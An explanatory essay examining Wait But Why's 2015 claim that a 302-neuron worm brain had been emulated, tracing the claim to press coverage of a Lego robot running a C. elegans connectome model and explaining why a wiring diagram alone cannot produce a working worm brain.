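# Wait But Why's claim that a 302-neuron "flatworm" brain had been emulated

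## What the article said about the worm

On 22 January 2015, Tim Urban wrote in *The AI Revolution* that people had "just recently been able to emulate a 1mm-long flatworm brain" with 302 neurons. Emulating a brain means running a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal workings, and through them its behaviour. Nobody had done this for the animal he described, *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), although biologists had known the wiring of its nervous system since 1986. Urban also called it a flatworm when it is a roundworm, but that mistake matters much less. The claim of emulation probably grew out of press reports about a Lego robot with software based on the worm's wiring.

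Urban founded the blog Wait But Why with Andrew Finn in 2013, and by the time Y Combinator (2018) interviewed him, people had read his posts on AI and other subjects millions of times. Knowledge at Wharton counted Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. The first part of *The AI Revolution* described the path from the narrow AI of the day to machines as capable as people, and then to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. In the second part, Urban asked when superintelligence might arrive and whether humanity would survive it. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended the series on the Future of Life Institute's website as "a perfect primer for the layperson". Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make such machines safe, agreed with most of what Urban had written. In *A reply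 to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Ray Kurzweil's 2006 book.

### From a worm to an ant to a mouse

According to Urban, a computer as capable as a human needs enough raw computing power and some way of making it smart. He offered three strategies for making it smart: copy the brain, copy evolution, or build a computer that does AI research and improves itself. The worm appears under the first strategy, in a passage headed "Plagiarise the brain" in the copy that Gizmodo republished under licence.

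The mild form of Urban's "plagiarism" of the brain borrows ideas from neuroscience, as artificial neural networks do. The extreme form is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would slice a real brain into thin layers, scan them, use software to assemble the scans into an accurate three-dimensional model, and run the model on a powerful computer. They would then have a machine "officially capable of everything the brain is capable of". Urban added that if the engineers were good enough, the brain's personality and memories would also be preserved, so a man called Jim, copied just before his death, might wake up in the computer as Jim.

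How far off was this? Urban answered with the worm, and set its 302 neurons against the 100 billion he gave for a human brain. He expected the comparison to discourage people, and so he reminded them of exponential progress "now that we've conquered the tiny worm brain". Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People have emulated a brain of 302 neurons.
2. Progress in this field is exponential.
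3. So an ant's brain may follow before too long, and after that a mouse's.
4. So emulating a human brain, which looked hopeless, is plausible.

(The text in Gizmodo's copy reads "we've not yet just recently been able to emulate", which is not English. Probably Urban had struck out "not yet" and the line through it got lost in the copying. The word "conquered" two sentences later settles what he meant.)

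Exponential growth does shrink gaps of this size. Going from 302 neurons to 100 billion is an increase by a factor of about 330 million, or about 28 doublings. At the rate Urban gave for computing power, one doubling every two years, that would take about 57 years. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so getting from the worm to the mouse would account for about 18 of the 28 doublings.

The worm is the only emulation on Urban's list that he describes as finished, and he forecasts the later ones from that one case. Without it, there is no trend to extend, only a hope that a first emulation will succeed and that others will follow at some unknown rate.

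Without the premise that the worm's brain had been emulated, the example can even support sceptics of brain emulation. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a survey of the field in 2025, puts their case roughly as follows: scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, so why expect anything bigger? Schons disagrees, pointing out that neuroscientists now have much richer data and that the worm projects received little money. That seems fair, since a small and poorly funded effort can fail even if emulation is possible. But the sceptics are right that the worm has not been convincingly emulated, which the article got wrong.

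Removing the worm claim would weaken Urban's case for reaching human-level machines by copying brains, but not his reasons for expecting them by other means. Brain emulation was one of three routes he described, and he thought the third, the self-improving computer, might be the most promising.

### The wrong worm

Despite their similar names, flatworms and roundworms belong to different phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom, just as insects and fish do. Flatworms, which include tapeworms and flukes, are in Platyhelminthes, and roundworms are in Nematoda.

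"Brain" is also loose, because 302 is the number of neurons in the whole nervous system of the hermaphrodite, the common form of *C. elegans*, which makes both eggs and sperm. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) gives 383 neurons for the rarer male, which has extra circuits in its tail for mating. A description from Simon Fraser University puts 20 of the hermaphrodite's neurons inside the pharynx, the muscular tube with which the worm feeds. The other 282 lie in clusters in the head and tail and along a nerve cord that runs down the body. The nearest thing to a brain, according to Emmons, is the nerve ring, a band of nervous tissue around the pharynx. Witvliet and colleagues reconstructed the "brains" of eight worms of different ages, which *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* describes as the nerve ring and a neighbouring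 cluster called the ventral ganglion. *The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult* counts 180 neurons in their adult network.

None of these errors affects the argument. Its steps are the same with "roundworm" in place of "flatworm". Using 180 neurons instead of 302 widens the gap between worm and human by less than one doubling, and Muehlhauser's correction of the human figure, from 100 billion to 86 billion, narrows it by about a fifth of a doubling. Both changes are small compared with a factor of hundreds of millions. But the argument fails if "emulate" is wrong, because the first premise is little more than the claim that the worm's brain had been emulated.

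### The map of 1986

A neuron is a cell that receives and passes on signals through long, thin extensions called processes. A synapse is a contact through which a neuron passes a signal to another cell. At a chemical synapse, the neuron releases a substance that acts on its neighbour. A gap junction joins two cells directly, so electrical current can flow between them. Synapses onto muscles, called neuromuscular junctions, allow the nervous system to move the body. A connectome is a map of all these contacts in a nervous system, showing which cells connect to which and how many times.

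The worm's connectome was the first of any animal. White, Southgate and colleagues published it in 1986 in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They fixed worms chemically, set them in resin and cut them crosswise into sections about 50 nanometres thick. They photographed the sections under an electron microscope and followed each nerve process from one photograph to the next, writing labels on the roughly 8,000 prints with drafting pens. They recorded each synapse from the side of both partner cells and rechecked any that turned up only once.

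Sydney Brenner, who had started the project, wanted a computer to do the tracing. The laboratory's machine filled a room and had 64 kilobytes of memory, and Emmons writes that John White and the technician Eileen Southgate eventually had to work by hand. The job took 15 years from when White started in 1969. Biologists later made the worm's neurons glow with a fluorescent protein, checked the map against living animals, and found only one tracing error.

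White and colleagues counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 neuromuscular junctions and 600 gap junctions in a typical hermaphrodite. They sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes by shape and connections. No single series of sections ran the whole length of a worm, so they pieced the map together from several animals, including one male. This worked because the layout hardly varies between worms, and they could match the same cells wherever two series overlapped.

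By 1986 biologists had sliced, scanned and reconstructed a nervous system, the first three steps of Urban's recipe, but they had not run it as a simulation. White and colleagues did not suppose that the map alone would make that possible, and they warned that it was unlikely to match exactly the connections that function in the living animal.

### Simulation and emulation

Whether anyone had taken the fourth step by 2015 depends on what counts as taking it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions that go back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the real system from the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it produces them in the same way. It is an emulation if the outputs match because the model reproduces the chain of causes inside the real system,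 "at a chosen level of biophysical detail".

Crawling is a good test case for the difference between simulation and emulation. *C. elegans* crawls by sending a wave of bends along its body. A few lines of code can send the same wave along a drawing of a worm, which is a passable simulation of crawling but includes no neurons. In an emulation, the wave would have to arise from model neurons exciting and inhibiting model muscles as the real ones do. An emulation should also produce behavior its makers didn't explicitly program, such as backing away from a touch on the head.

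Zanichelli and colleagues give a different example, a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

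The phrase "at a chosen level" would let a modeller choose a very coarse level and claim success. Zanichelli and colleagues try to prevent this by setting a minimum standard that a model must meet before it is even a candidate. They grade models on criteria that include the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the detail of each neuron, and whether connections change over time. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They treat how closely a model's predictions match the animal as a separate question. In his guide, Schons sets a similar minimum and also requires a virtual body. He wrote in October 2025 that no brain model should yet count as fully biologically accurate.

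Many people use the words more loosely. Zanichelli and colleagues say that "simulation" and "emulation" are often interchangeable in practice, and Schons refers to existing models of worms, fish and flies, accurate or not, as "brain emulation models". Conversely, some people use "simulation" for something close to what others would call an emulation. In *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, the blogger lennxa quotes Michael Skuhersky's definition, which requires a good "simulation" of a nervous system to replicate its functionality and reliably predict what the real one will do next from the same initial conditions.

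Urban's argument requires a strong sense of "emulate", though a charitable reader could perhaps defend his sentence on its own by taking the word in a weak sense. He had just defined an emulation as a computer that can do everything the brain can do, and the progression from worm to mouse leads to Jim only if every step is an emulation of that kind. A program that reproduces a few of a mouse's movements is very little evidence that a person could wake up inside a computer.

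### What would have to grow exponentially

Even if somebody had emulated the worm, the second premise would still need a defence. Muehlhauser denied that the emulation existed and objected separately to the extrapolation. Urban's figures for the growth of the technology were for computing power. He cited Moore's law and Kurzweil's measure of how many calculations per second $1,000 will buy. Muehlhauser replied that computing power grows so quickly that it probably won't be what limits brain emulation, and that scanning resolution and knowledge of neuroscience are likely to lag far behind it. He referred readers to the second chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and suspected that "approximately zero neuroscientists" shared the hope of reverse-engineering the brain by 2030, which Urban had reported as an optimistic estimate.

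The worm illustrates his point well. By Schons's figures, a digital neuron with its synapses usually takes between 1 million and 10 million operations per second, so 302 of them need about 3 billion at most. Urban reckoned that $1,000 bought 10 trillion calculations per second in 2015, more than 3,000 times as much. Operations and calculations are not quite the same unit, and a finer model of each neuron would need more computation. Still, a lack of computing power can hardly be why nobody had emulated such a small nervous system.

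Scanning and reconstruction have become far cheaper, though more slowly than computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm map and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. That means the cost halved about every five years over some four decades, while Urban has computing power doubling every two years. Knowledge of neuroscience can't be plotted on a comparable curve. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed of links between processors limit emulation at the scale of a mammal's brain, but they regard the shortage of data as more fundamental. In 2025 they still listed getting from a circuit's structure to its function as an unsolved problem.

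## How the claim arose, spread and was corrected

Urban did not name a source for his sentence about the worm, but a likely one is a Lego robot that had been in the news for two months. Timothy Busbice, a founder of OpenWorm, built the robot. OpenWorm is an open-science project that has been building a computer model of *C. elegans*, cell by cell, since 2010–2011. Busbice had connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to the robot's sensors and wheels, and he reported that the robot behaved like a worm. By December 2014 the website ScienceAlert was reporting that researchers had uploaded a worm.

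### The Lego robot

Busbice wanted to find out whether the wiring of a nervous system, without the chemistry inside its cells, is enough to produce behaviour. In "The Robotic Worm", his chapter in O'Reilly Media's *BioCoder #5* (2014), his answer was "a resounding yes, at least for simpler animals".

He ran a separate small program for each neuron with recorded connections (300 of the 302), and the programs sent one another numbers over a computer network. Busbice (2022), in *Details of C Elegans Neurorobotics*, gives most of the rules. When the robot drove towards a wall, this is what happened:

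1. A sonar sensor measured the distance to the wall. At 20 centimetres or less, a program stimulated the simulated neurons that in a real worm respond to a touch on the nose.
2. Each neuron that fired sent a number to every neuron it connects to. The number was the count of contacts between the two cells, so three synapses meant a 3. If the sending neuron uses GABA, a chemical that Busbice assumed always inhibits, the number was negative.
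3. The receiving neuron added up what came in. Once the sum passed a threshold, the same for every neuron, it fired and started again from zero. It also went back to zero if 200 milliseconds passed without a message.
4. The signals spread through the network to the motor neurons, which sent their own numbers to a grid of cells standing for the worm's body muscles.
5. Another program added up the muscles on the left and those on the right, and used the two totals to set the speeds of the left and right wheels.

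The threshold was 15. A neuron that received inputs of 3, 6 and 7 in quick succession would reach 16 and fire. If it also received a −2, it would reach only 14 and would not fire.

The robot stopped near a wall, backed up, turned a little and drove on. Nobody had programmed it to reverse at walls, and Busbice was surprised when it did. A microphone was connected to the neurons that detect food, and a loud enough whistle made the robot move forward. Busbice also switched off neurons that biologists had destroyed in live worms, and reported similar effects on behaviour. Once the network was running, it hardly needed the sensors, because so many neurons connect back to the ones that stimulated them. It kept going for 24 hours after the first stimulus, until Busbice stopped it.

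The robot's responses to touch are less convincing. Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* quoted Lucy Black's report on the website I Programmer that touching the front and rear sensors "made the robot move forward and back accordingly". Taken in that order, the robot drove forward when touched at the front and backward when touched at the rear, the opposite of what a worm does. Busbice himself paired them the same way, which makes loose wording a less likely explanation. He also got only a feeble response to a harsh touch until he raised the weights of the neurons concerned to 20, above the firing threshold. He disliked doing this because it came close to forcing the behaviour he wanted. After eight to ten minutes, messages piled up faster than the busiest programs could read them, the neurons drifted out of step, and the robot became more erratic.

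Busbice acknowledged his model's simplifications. It had no neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on neurons without a synapse. It treated gap junctions like chemical synapses and gave every neuron the same timing. It also ignored distance, although some of the worm's neurons run the length of its body. He called the experiment "purely Connectomics".

### From wiring to uploading

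The first people to pass the story on mostly understood what Busbice had done. Black wrote only that "it is claimed" the robot behaved in ways similar to a worm. *The Worm in the Machine*, posted on the discussion site MetaFilter on 17 November 2014, described the robot as acting "kinda sorta" as a worm would. The same month, a contributor to the forum LessWrong wrote in *Simulating C. elegans* that OpenWorm had "tried just fudging it", building a simulation from the connectome even though it might not hold all the relevant information.

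The word "upload" probably contributed to the confusion. It ordinarily means copying a program onto another machine, but in writing about the future, uploading a mind means emulating a brain. The MetaFilter post said Busbice had uploaded "a neural mapping" into the robot, and immediately added that this was not the dream of uploading one's consciousness. Quartz's *This Lego robot is controlled entirely by a worm's brain* also used "uploaded" for copying software to the robot, but its headline encouraged the other reading. Even the ordinary sense didn't fit Busbice's first version, in which the neuron programs ran on an ordinary computer and sent wheel speeds to the robot by Bluetooth.

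Smithsonian magazine began its article with the idea of uploading your brain to achieve digital immortality, and introduced the robot as a first step in "whole-brain emulation". But it also warned that "the simulation isn't exact" and gave the simplified firing thresholds as an example. ScienceAlert also began with a human mind living forever in a computer, then told readers that an international team had "managed to do just that" with the roundworm. Urban made the same false claim a month or so later.

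Other reports fell somewhere in between. Engadget's *Lego car becomes an avatar for a worm* (2014) reported that Busbice had trained the robot to follow sound, then in the next sentence that the robot did things nobody had programmed. The robot was not trained, and its microphone measured only loudness, so it could not tell where a whistle came from. The report also confused the worm's genome with its wiring. New Scientist was more accurate. In the passage that Wei (2014) quoted in *First digital animal* on 31 December, the magazine explained the weights, the threshold and the reset to zero. It overstated the match by describing the artificial cells as connected "in exactly the same way" as the worm's, but it made clear that a cell-for-cell digital copy was still to come.

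In the New Statesman article *Is a worm's brain in a Lego robot alive, or just creepy?*, Steadman (2014) wrote that the robot had no memory and could not learn. He supposed that the same was true of real worms, and called the robot "an accurate copy of a worm's brain put inside a machine body". Real worms do learn, so he should have counted this limitation against the copy. He was more careful about human brains, pointing out that linking 285 million of these models would match the number of neurons in a human brain but would not produce one, because the structure would be wrong.

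CNN's *Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot* had a very bold headline but included some of the best caveats. Stephen Larson, OpenWorm's coordinator, told CNN that the project had come only 20 to 30 percent of the way. He said the model's neurons were connected "in roughly the same way" as the animal's, and that much had been left out. He described the robot as a "left-field" suggestion from a contributor who had reused the project's material. Anyone who finished the article would have learned that OpenWorm did not claim to have emulated the worm. Writers who took the story from CNN did not always pass that on. Allen's *Mind of a Worm Uploaded to a LEGO Robot*, for example, began with "a digital clone of the mind of a roundworm".

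Journalists were not the only ones to blame. According to Giant Freakin Robot's *What Happens When You Put A Worm's Brain Inside A Robot?*, Busbice said that the robot responded to its surroundings "in the same manner as the biological worm", a much stronger claim than the "worm-like behaviors" he described in "The Robotic Worm". Some people close to the project were uneasy about the attention. A blogger at the Neuroscience Information Framework, in *Worm brain in Robot body!*, was pleased to have caught the media's imagination but wished it all sounded "a little more like science and less like science fiction".

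### Could the robot count as an emulation?

In *What is Connectomic AI?* (2022), Busbice writes that he "emulated the C elegans connectome in 2013-2014". A connectome is less than a brain, but there is a decent argument for calling his model an emulation. The definition of emulation leaves the level of detail open, and one possible level is whole cells and the contacts between them. Busbice's model has nearly every neuron, and a signal from the nose reaches the muscles by the routes mapped in the connectome. The network produces the behaviour without anyone having scripted it. The experiments with missing neurons are the best evidence for this view, since a program that only imitated a worm's outward behaviour would have no neurons to remove.

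We can't learn much from the robot's behaviour because it is so simple. Markert, in *Ghost in the Shell*, concedes that a robot which bumps into an obstacle, backs off and tries another angle is easy to program. Many networks would do the same, including ones that work nothing like a worm's. Busbice judged the likeness by watching, and he could adjust the weights when he didn't like what he saw. The experiments with missing neurons could have tested the model more strictly, but there were only two. If the model really did reverse the animal's response to touch, it failed one of the few checks available.

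Jeff Kaufman made the case against in December 2014, a month before Urban's article. Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, quoted ScienceAlert's "managed to do just that" and replied that OpenWorm had built a robot that could do some of the things a worm can do. He gave three reasons why this fell short of uploading:

- Even in a simple model, a neuron's behaviour depends on the strengths of its connections and on its threshold, and nobody could read those off a real worm.
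- Worms learn. They can come to associate a temperature with food, for example, and then seek it out. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so Kaufman inferred that the strengths must change. In the simulations they were fixed.
- Nobody had taken the strengths from any individual animal, so there was no particular worm that anyone could be said to have uploaded.

Kaufman mistakenly thought Busbice had set every connection to +1 or −1. Busbice had used the number of contacts. Kaufman's argument still holds, because a count of contacts doesn't measure strength either. If two neurons meet at three synapses, the map shows a 3 whether those synapses are strong or weak.

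A commenter on Kaufman's post thought Busbice had been lucky to get even these "Braitenberg-like behaviors". The term refers to Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which seem to have fears and desires though they are little more than sensors wired to wheels. "Lucky" may be too harsh, since the wiring did come from a worm. But Braitenberg's vehicles are a good reason not to conclude that a robot has a worm's mind because of how it swerves.

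### The words "not yet"

Gizmodo's copy of Urban's sentence contains the garbled phrase "not yet just recently", probably because it dropped the strikethrough on "not yet". If so, Urban first wrote that nobody had emulated the worm, and changed the sentence before he published it. This is the best clue to whether the robot led him to the sentence.

The surrounding sentences fit that history. Urban has just asked how far away whole brain emulation is, and his answer begins "Well so far", which leads more naturally into "we've not yet been able to" than into news of a success. He then supposes that the comparison with the human brain makes the project look hopeless, which makes more sense after a failure with 302 neurons than after a first success. So his draft may well have been right about the worm, and he may have introduced the error while updating it.

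Alternatively, Urban may have published "just recently" and later inserted "not yet" as a correction, with a strikethrough on "just recently" that was then lost. This seems less likely, because the text still says two sentences later that the worm brain has been "conquered", and anyone correcting the first claim would have had good reason to change the second. Muehlhauser, quoting the sentence in May 2015, gave it as "[We have] just recently been able to emulate", which is how it would read with "not yet" crossed out.

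The case for the robot as Urban's source rests mainly on timing. "Just recently" fits a story that ran from November 2014 into January 2015, and a science news blog relayed CNN's report on 22 January, the day Urban published. IFLScience's *Scientists Put A Worm's Mind Into A Robot's Body* (2014) mentions a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons, as Urban does, but so does almost any description of the animal, so these details don't identify his source. Smithsonian magazine, ScienceAlert and CNN all correctly called it a roundworm, so "flatworm" was probably Urban's own mistake. The struck-out "not yet" and the robot as his source are both inferences, though I'd be surprised by a better explanation for either.

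### How far the article and the claim travelled

The first part of Urban's series had 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second part appeared, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose author expected it to become the standard popular introduction to AI risk for the next few years. The second part must have appeared less than two weeks after the first, since Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, linked to both on 4 February. Besides Gizmodo's licensed copy, at least one personal blog reproduced the first part that February. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later included the first part among the audio versions of its course readings.

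This shows how many people could have come across the worm sentence, but not how many believed it or passed it on. The passage Kottke quoted was about machines improving themselves. In a MetaFilter discussion of the series that month, *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), one reader worried about an AI that obeys an order to maximise human happiness by growing vats of contented brain tissue. The worm claim was one sentence in a very long article, and probably few readers gave it much thought.

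The later repetitions that can be dated come from the press stories about the robot. Around 2017 the Lifeboat Foundation posted a text that matches ScienceAlert's almost word for word. The opening no longer presented the worm as news, but the text kept the claim that researchers had "managed to do just that". In July 2018 Fanatical Futurist's *Scientists put a worms mind into a Lego robot to control it* repeated that OpenWorm had simulated the worm's brain and uploaded it into a robot, citing Smithsonian magazine. The false claim would therefore have continued to circulate even if Urban had never written about worms.

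### "No we haven't"

Muehlhauser's reply to Urban appeared on 20 May 2015, almost four months after the article. He responded to quotations from the two posts one by one, often with a paragraph of explanation, but his only response to the sentence about the flatworm was "No we haven't."

The correction was accurate but easy to miss. Three weeks later, Guan recommended the series on the Future of Life Institute's website without mentioning any errors. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a reader named Rob Miles hoped that Urban would work the corrections into a revised version. It is unclear whether Urban ever changed the worm sentence, but Gizmodo's copy still has the original. In June 2020 another reader asked Muehlhauser to explain why the answer was no, since "the video seemed convincing", but nobody replied. The reader didn't say which video, but it was most likely Busbice's film of the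 robot backing away from a wall.

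## Why a wiring diagram does not give a working worm brain

The 1986 wiring diagram shows which of the worm's neurons touch and at how many places. To run it, a programmer also has to know how strongly each contact acts and what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Electron microscopes can't measure either, because they work only on sliced, dead tissue, as an essay in Asterisk explains. The programmer has to get the missing values from other experiments or guess them.

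The simplest model of a neuron is the threshold rule, which Busbice's robot used with a few additions. In general form, neuron $i$ fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j > \theta_i$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is firing and 0 if it isn't, and $\theta_i$ is the threshold of neuron $i$. The connection weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of $j$'s effect on $i$, positive if $j$ excites $i$ and negative if $j$ inhibits it. The wiring diagram shows which weights are zero, since under this rule neurons that don't touch have no direct effect on each other. It doesn't give the values of the other weights or the thresholds.

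### One wiring diagram, two worms

Suppose a touch neuron has one synapse onto a "forward" neuron, which makes the worm crawl forward, and one onto a "reverse" neuron, which makes it back up. The forward and reverse neurons both have a threshold of 1. If the synapse onto the forward neuron has a weight of 2 and the one onto the reverse neuron has a weight of 0.5, a touch makes only the forward neuron fire, and the worm crawls forward. If the weights are swapped, the same touch makes the worm back up, even though its wiring diagram is the same.

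Counting contacts helps a little. If the touch neuron had five synapses onto one cell and one onto the other, it would be reasonable to guess that it affects the first cell more. But a count is never negative, so it can't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. With 10 connections of unknown sign, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible models. With 2,000 there are about $10^{602}$.

Data on neurotransmitters, the chemicals that neurons release at synapses, narrow the choice. Biologists can often predict a connection's sign from the transmitter that the sender makes and the receptors that the receiver makes. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, took such predictions from the EleganSign database, which gives signs for 1,740 of the worm's chemical connections and lists 1,864 as unknown or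 complex. If the predictions are right, they cut the number of possible sign patterns from about $10^{1085}$ to about $10^{561}$. Churchland and colleagues made 452 of the remaining connections, chosen at random, inhibitory, matching the 24 percent of predicted connections that are inhibitory. Even if that share is exactly right, about $10^{447}$ patterns fit it.

The numbers are large partly because a single neuron may excite some of its partners and inhibit others. *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* therefore considers a sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for each connection, whereas an earlier model had one for each neuron. With only one sign per neuron, 300 neurons would allow about $10^{90}$ patterns.

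Many of the $10^{561}$ patterns would probably produce much the same behaviour, and someone who could test the unknown connections one by one would need only 1,864 experiments. But such tests are slow. For decades biologists had to place an electrode on each cell, a technique called patch clamping, and Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once.

### Voltages instead of spikes

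The threshold rule suits neurons that send spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing pulses of voltage. Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to send them. Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013), in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*, noted that genome sequencing and electrical recordings had consistently found no evidence of classical sodium-driven spikes. The worm's neurons mostly give graded responses, so a stronger input produces a larger change in voltage, which passes on a stronger signal. In the example above, a graded reverse neuron with an input of 0.5 would send a weak signal instead of none. The worm's direction would then depend on how its muscles combined a strong forward signal with a weak reverse one.

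For graded neurons, modellers use a membrane equation, which adds up the electric currents flowing into and out of a cell. The version in *Spatiotemporal Feedback and Network Structure Drive and Encode Caenorhabditis elegans Locomotion* is, with its terms written out,

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -G^{c}_i(V_i-E_{cell}) - \sum_j G^{g}_{ij}(V_i-V_j) - \sum_j G^{s}_{ij}\,s_j(V_i-E_j) + I^{ext}_i$$

$V_i$ is the voltage across the membrane of neuron $i$, and the equation gives the rate at which it changes. The leak current, $G^{c}_i(V_i-E_{cell})$, pulls the voltage back towards its resting value. The gap-junction current depends on the voltage difference between two joined cells and tends to reduce it. The synaptic current pulls the receiving cell's voltage towards a reversal potential, $E_j$, and this pull is stronger when the sending cell is more active. A synapse excites the receiving cell if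 the reversal potential is above that cell's voltage and inhibits it if the reversal potential is below.

| Quantity | Meaning | Known from the wiring? |
|---|---|---|
| $C_i$ | Capacitance, or how much charge it takes to change the voltage | No |
| $G^{c}_i$ and $E_{cell}$ | Strength of the leak, and the resting voltage | No |
| $G^{g}_{ij}$ | Strength of the gap junctions between $i$ and $j$ | Their number, but not how well they conduct |
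| $G^{s}_{ij}$ | Strength of the synapses from $j$ to $i$ | Their number, but not how strong they are |
| $E_j$ | Reversal potential, which decides the sign | No, though neurotransmitter data help |
| $s_j$ | How active $j$'s synapses are at a given voltage | No |
| $I^{ext}_i$ | Current from outside, such as a touch | No, the experimenter chooses it |

The same wiring can raise or lower a cell's voltage depending on the synapse's reversal potential, which is one of the unknowns. If a cell that would rest at −40 millivolts on its own has a single fully active synapse as strong as its leak, its voltage settles halfway between −40 and the reversal potential. It rises to −20 if the reversal potential is 0, and falls to −60 if the reversal potential is −80.

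The network in *Spatiotemporal Feedback* has 279 neurons, 6,393 synaptic connections and 890 gap junctions. With three values for each neuron and one strength for each connection, a model needs more than 8,000 numbers, not counting the signs. Modellers usually reduce this number by making assumptions. For example, *Functionality and Robustness of Injured Connectomic Dynamics in C. elegans* treats all neurons as identical except for their connections. This is a sensible way to get a model running, but it leaves out any differences between cells that don't come from the wiring.

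Those differences could matter a good deal. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* bases each neuron's own behaviour on electrical recordings from worm neurons. With no input or added bias, a neuron in the model can rest in a state of either low or high activity. A cell like this can stay switched on after its input stops, and a wiring diagram does not show which cells do this.

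### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neuropeptides, and monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin, can drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a suitable receptor, so anatomists can't trace their routes from one photograph to the next. In 2016 Bentley and colleagues inferred possible routes from gene activity instead. Peixoto's *celegans_extrasynaptic* describes their maps as linking each neuron that releases a transmitter to every neuron with a receptor for it, at any distance. The maps covered four monoamines, and 15 neuropeptides with 12 receptors. They show which signals are possible, but not when a neuron sends one or how much of it arrives.

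*Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) proposes a model in which the worm's working network is a changing mix of five layers: electrical, synaptic, monoamine, neuropeptide and hormonal. The ordinary connectome covers only the electrical and synaptic layers.

Neuropeptides can also make a connection excitatory when neurotransmitter data suggest it is inhibitory. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, report that the neuron AFD excites its partner AIY because of peptides. AFD also has the machinery to inhibit AIY with the transmitter glutamate, so a modeller relying on transmitter data would reasonably mark the connection as inhibitory. Neurotransmitter data do predict other cases correctly. Biologists had predicted from gene activity that the neuron SAAD inhibits OLL, and when Randi and colleagues stimulated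 SAAD, OLL's activity fell.

### Weights that change

Even a complete list of weights would soon be out of date, because worms learn, as Kaufman pointed out. In the worked example, training could be as simple as swapping the 2 and the 0.5. According to Asterisk, learning also alters properties of the neurons themselves, including their thresholds. So a modeller needs both the values at the moment of the scan and a rule for how experience changes them.

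Some changes are quick. *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity* reports rapid habituation, in which a response to a repeated stimulus fades. It also reports that the influence of interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons) shifted without obvious changes in their activity. Individual worms also differ, even when they are genetic clones. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* is by a neuroscientist who spent thousands of hours watching worms and noticed that some were fast, some were slow, and some liked to be next to walls.

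### Stimulating one neuron at a time

An experimenter can activate one neuron and see which others respond, rather than inferring signals from the anatomy. David Dalrymple planned to do this across the worm's nervous system in a project called Nemaload, but abandoned it in 2012. Randi and colleagues did this kind of experiment on the worm's head.

The researchers engineered worms whose neurons respond to pulses of light and glow more brightly when calcium builds up inside them, a sign of activity. Other fluorescent colours let them identify each cell. They held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes and, every 30 seconds, aimed a pulse at a single neuron, mostly chosen at random, while recording the rest. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

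Randi and colleagues classed 1,310 of those pairs, about 6 percent, as functionally connected because stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity. About 11 percent of these connections were inhibitory. Both figures are probably too low, because the statistical test was strict and left many pairs undecided, and a fall in activity is visible only if the neuron was already active. Two functionally connected neurons may not share a synapse, since the signal may have travelled through several other cells.

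For a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues needed predictions that included indirect routes, so they ran a simulation that took its weights from the synapse counts and its signs from gene activity. The wiring was clearly of some use. Directly connected neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the network, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But the overall fit was poor. It scored below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, meaning the predictions were worse than assigning every pair the average response. The experimenters detected no signal between the neurons in a large share of the directly wired pairs.

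Randi and colleagues tested whether the weights and signs were simply wrong by letting a computer choose the ones that best matched their measurements, without adding any connections to the map. The fit improved but was still poor. This is the most telling result in the atlas, because better weights and signs should have closed most of the gap if they were the only problem. It isn't conclusive, since the simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and other cell properties, some of which may be wrong.

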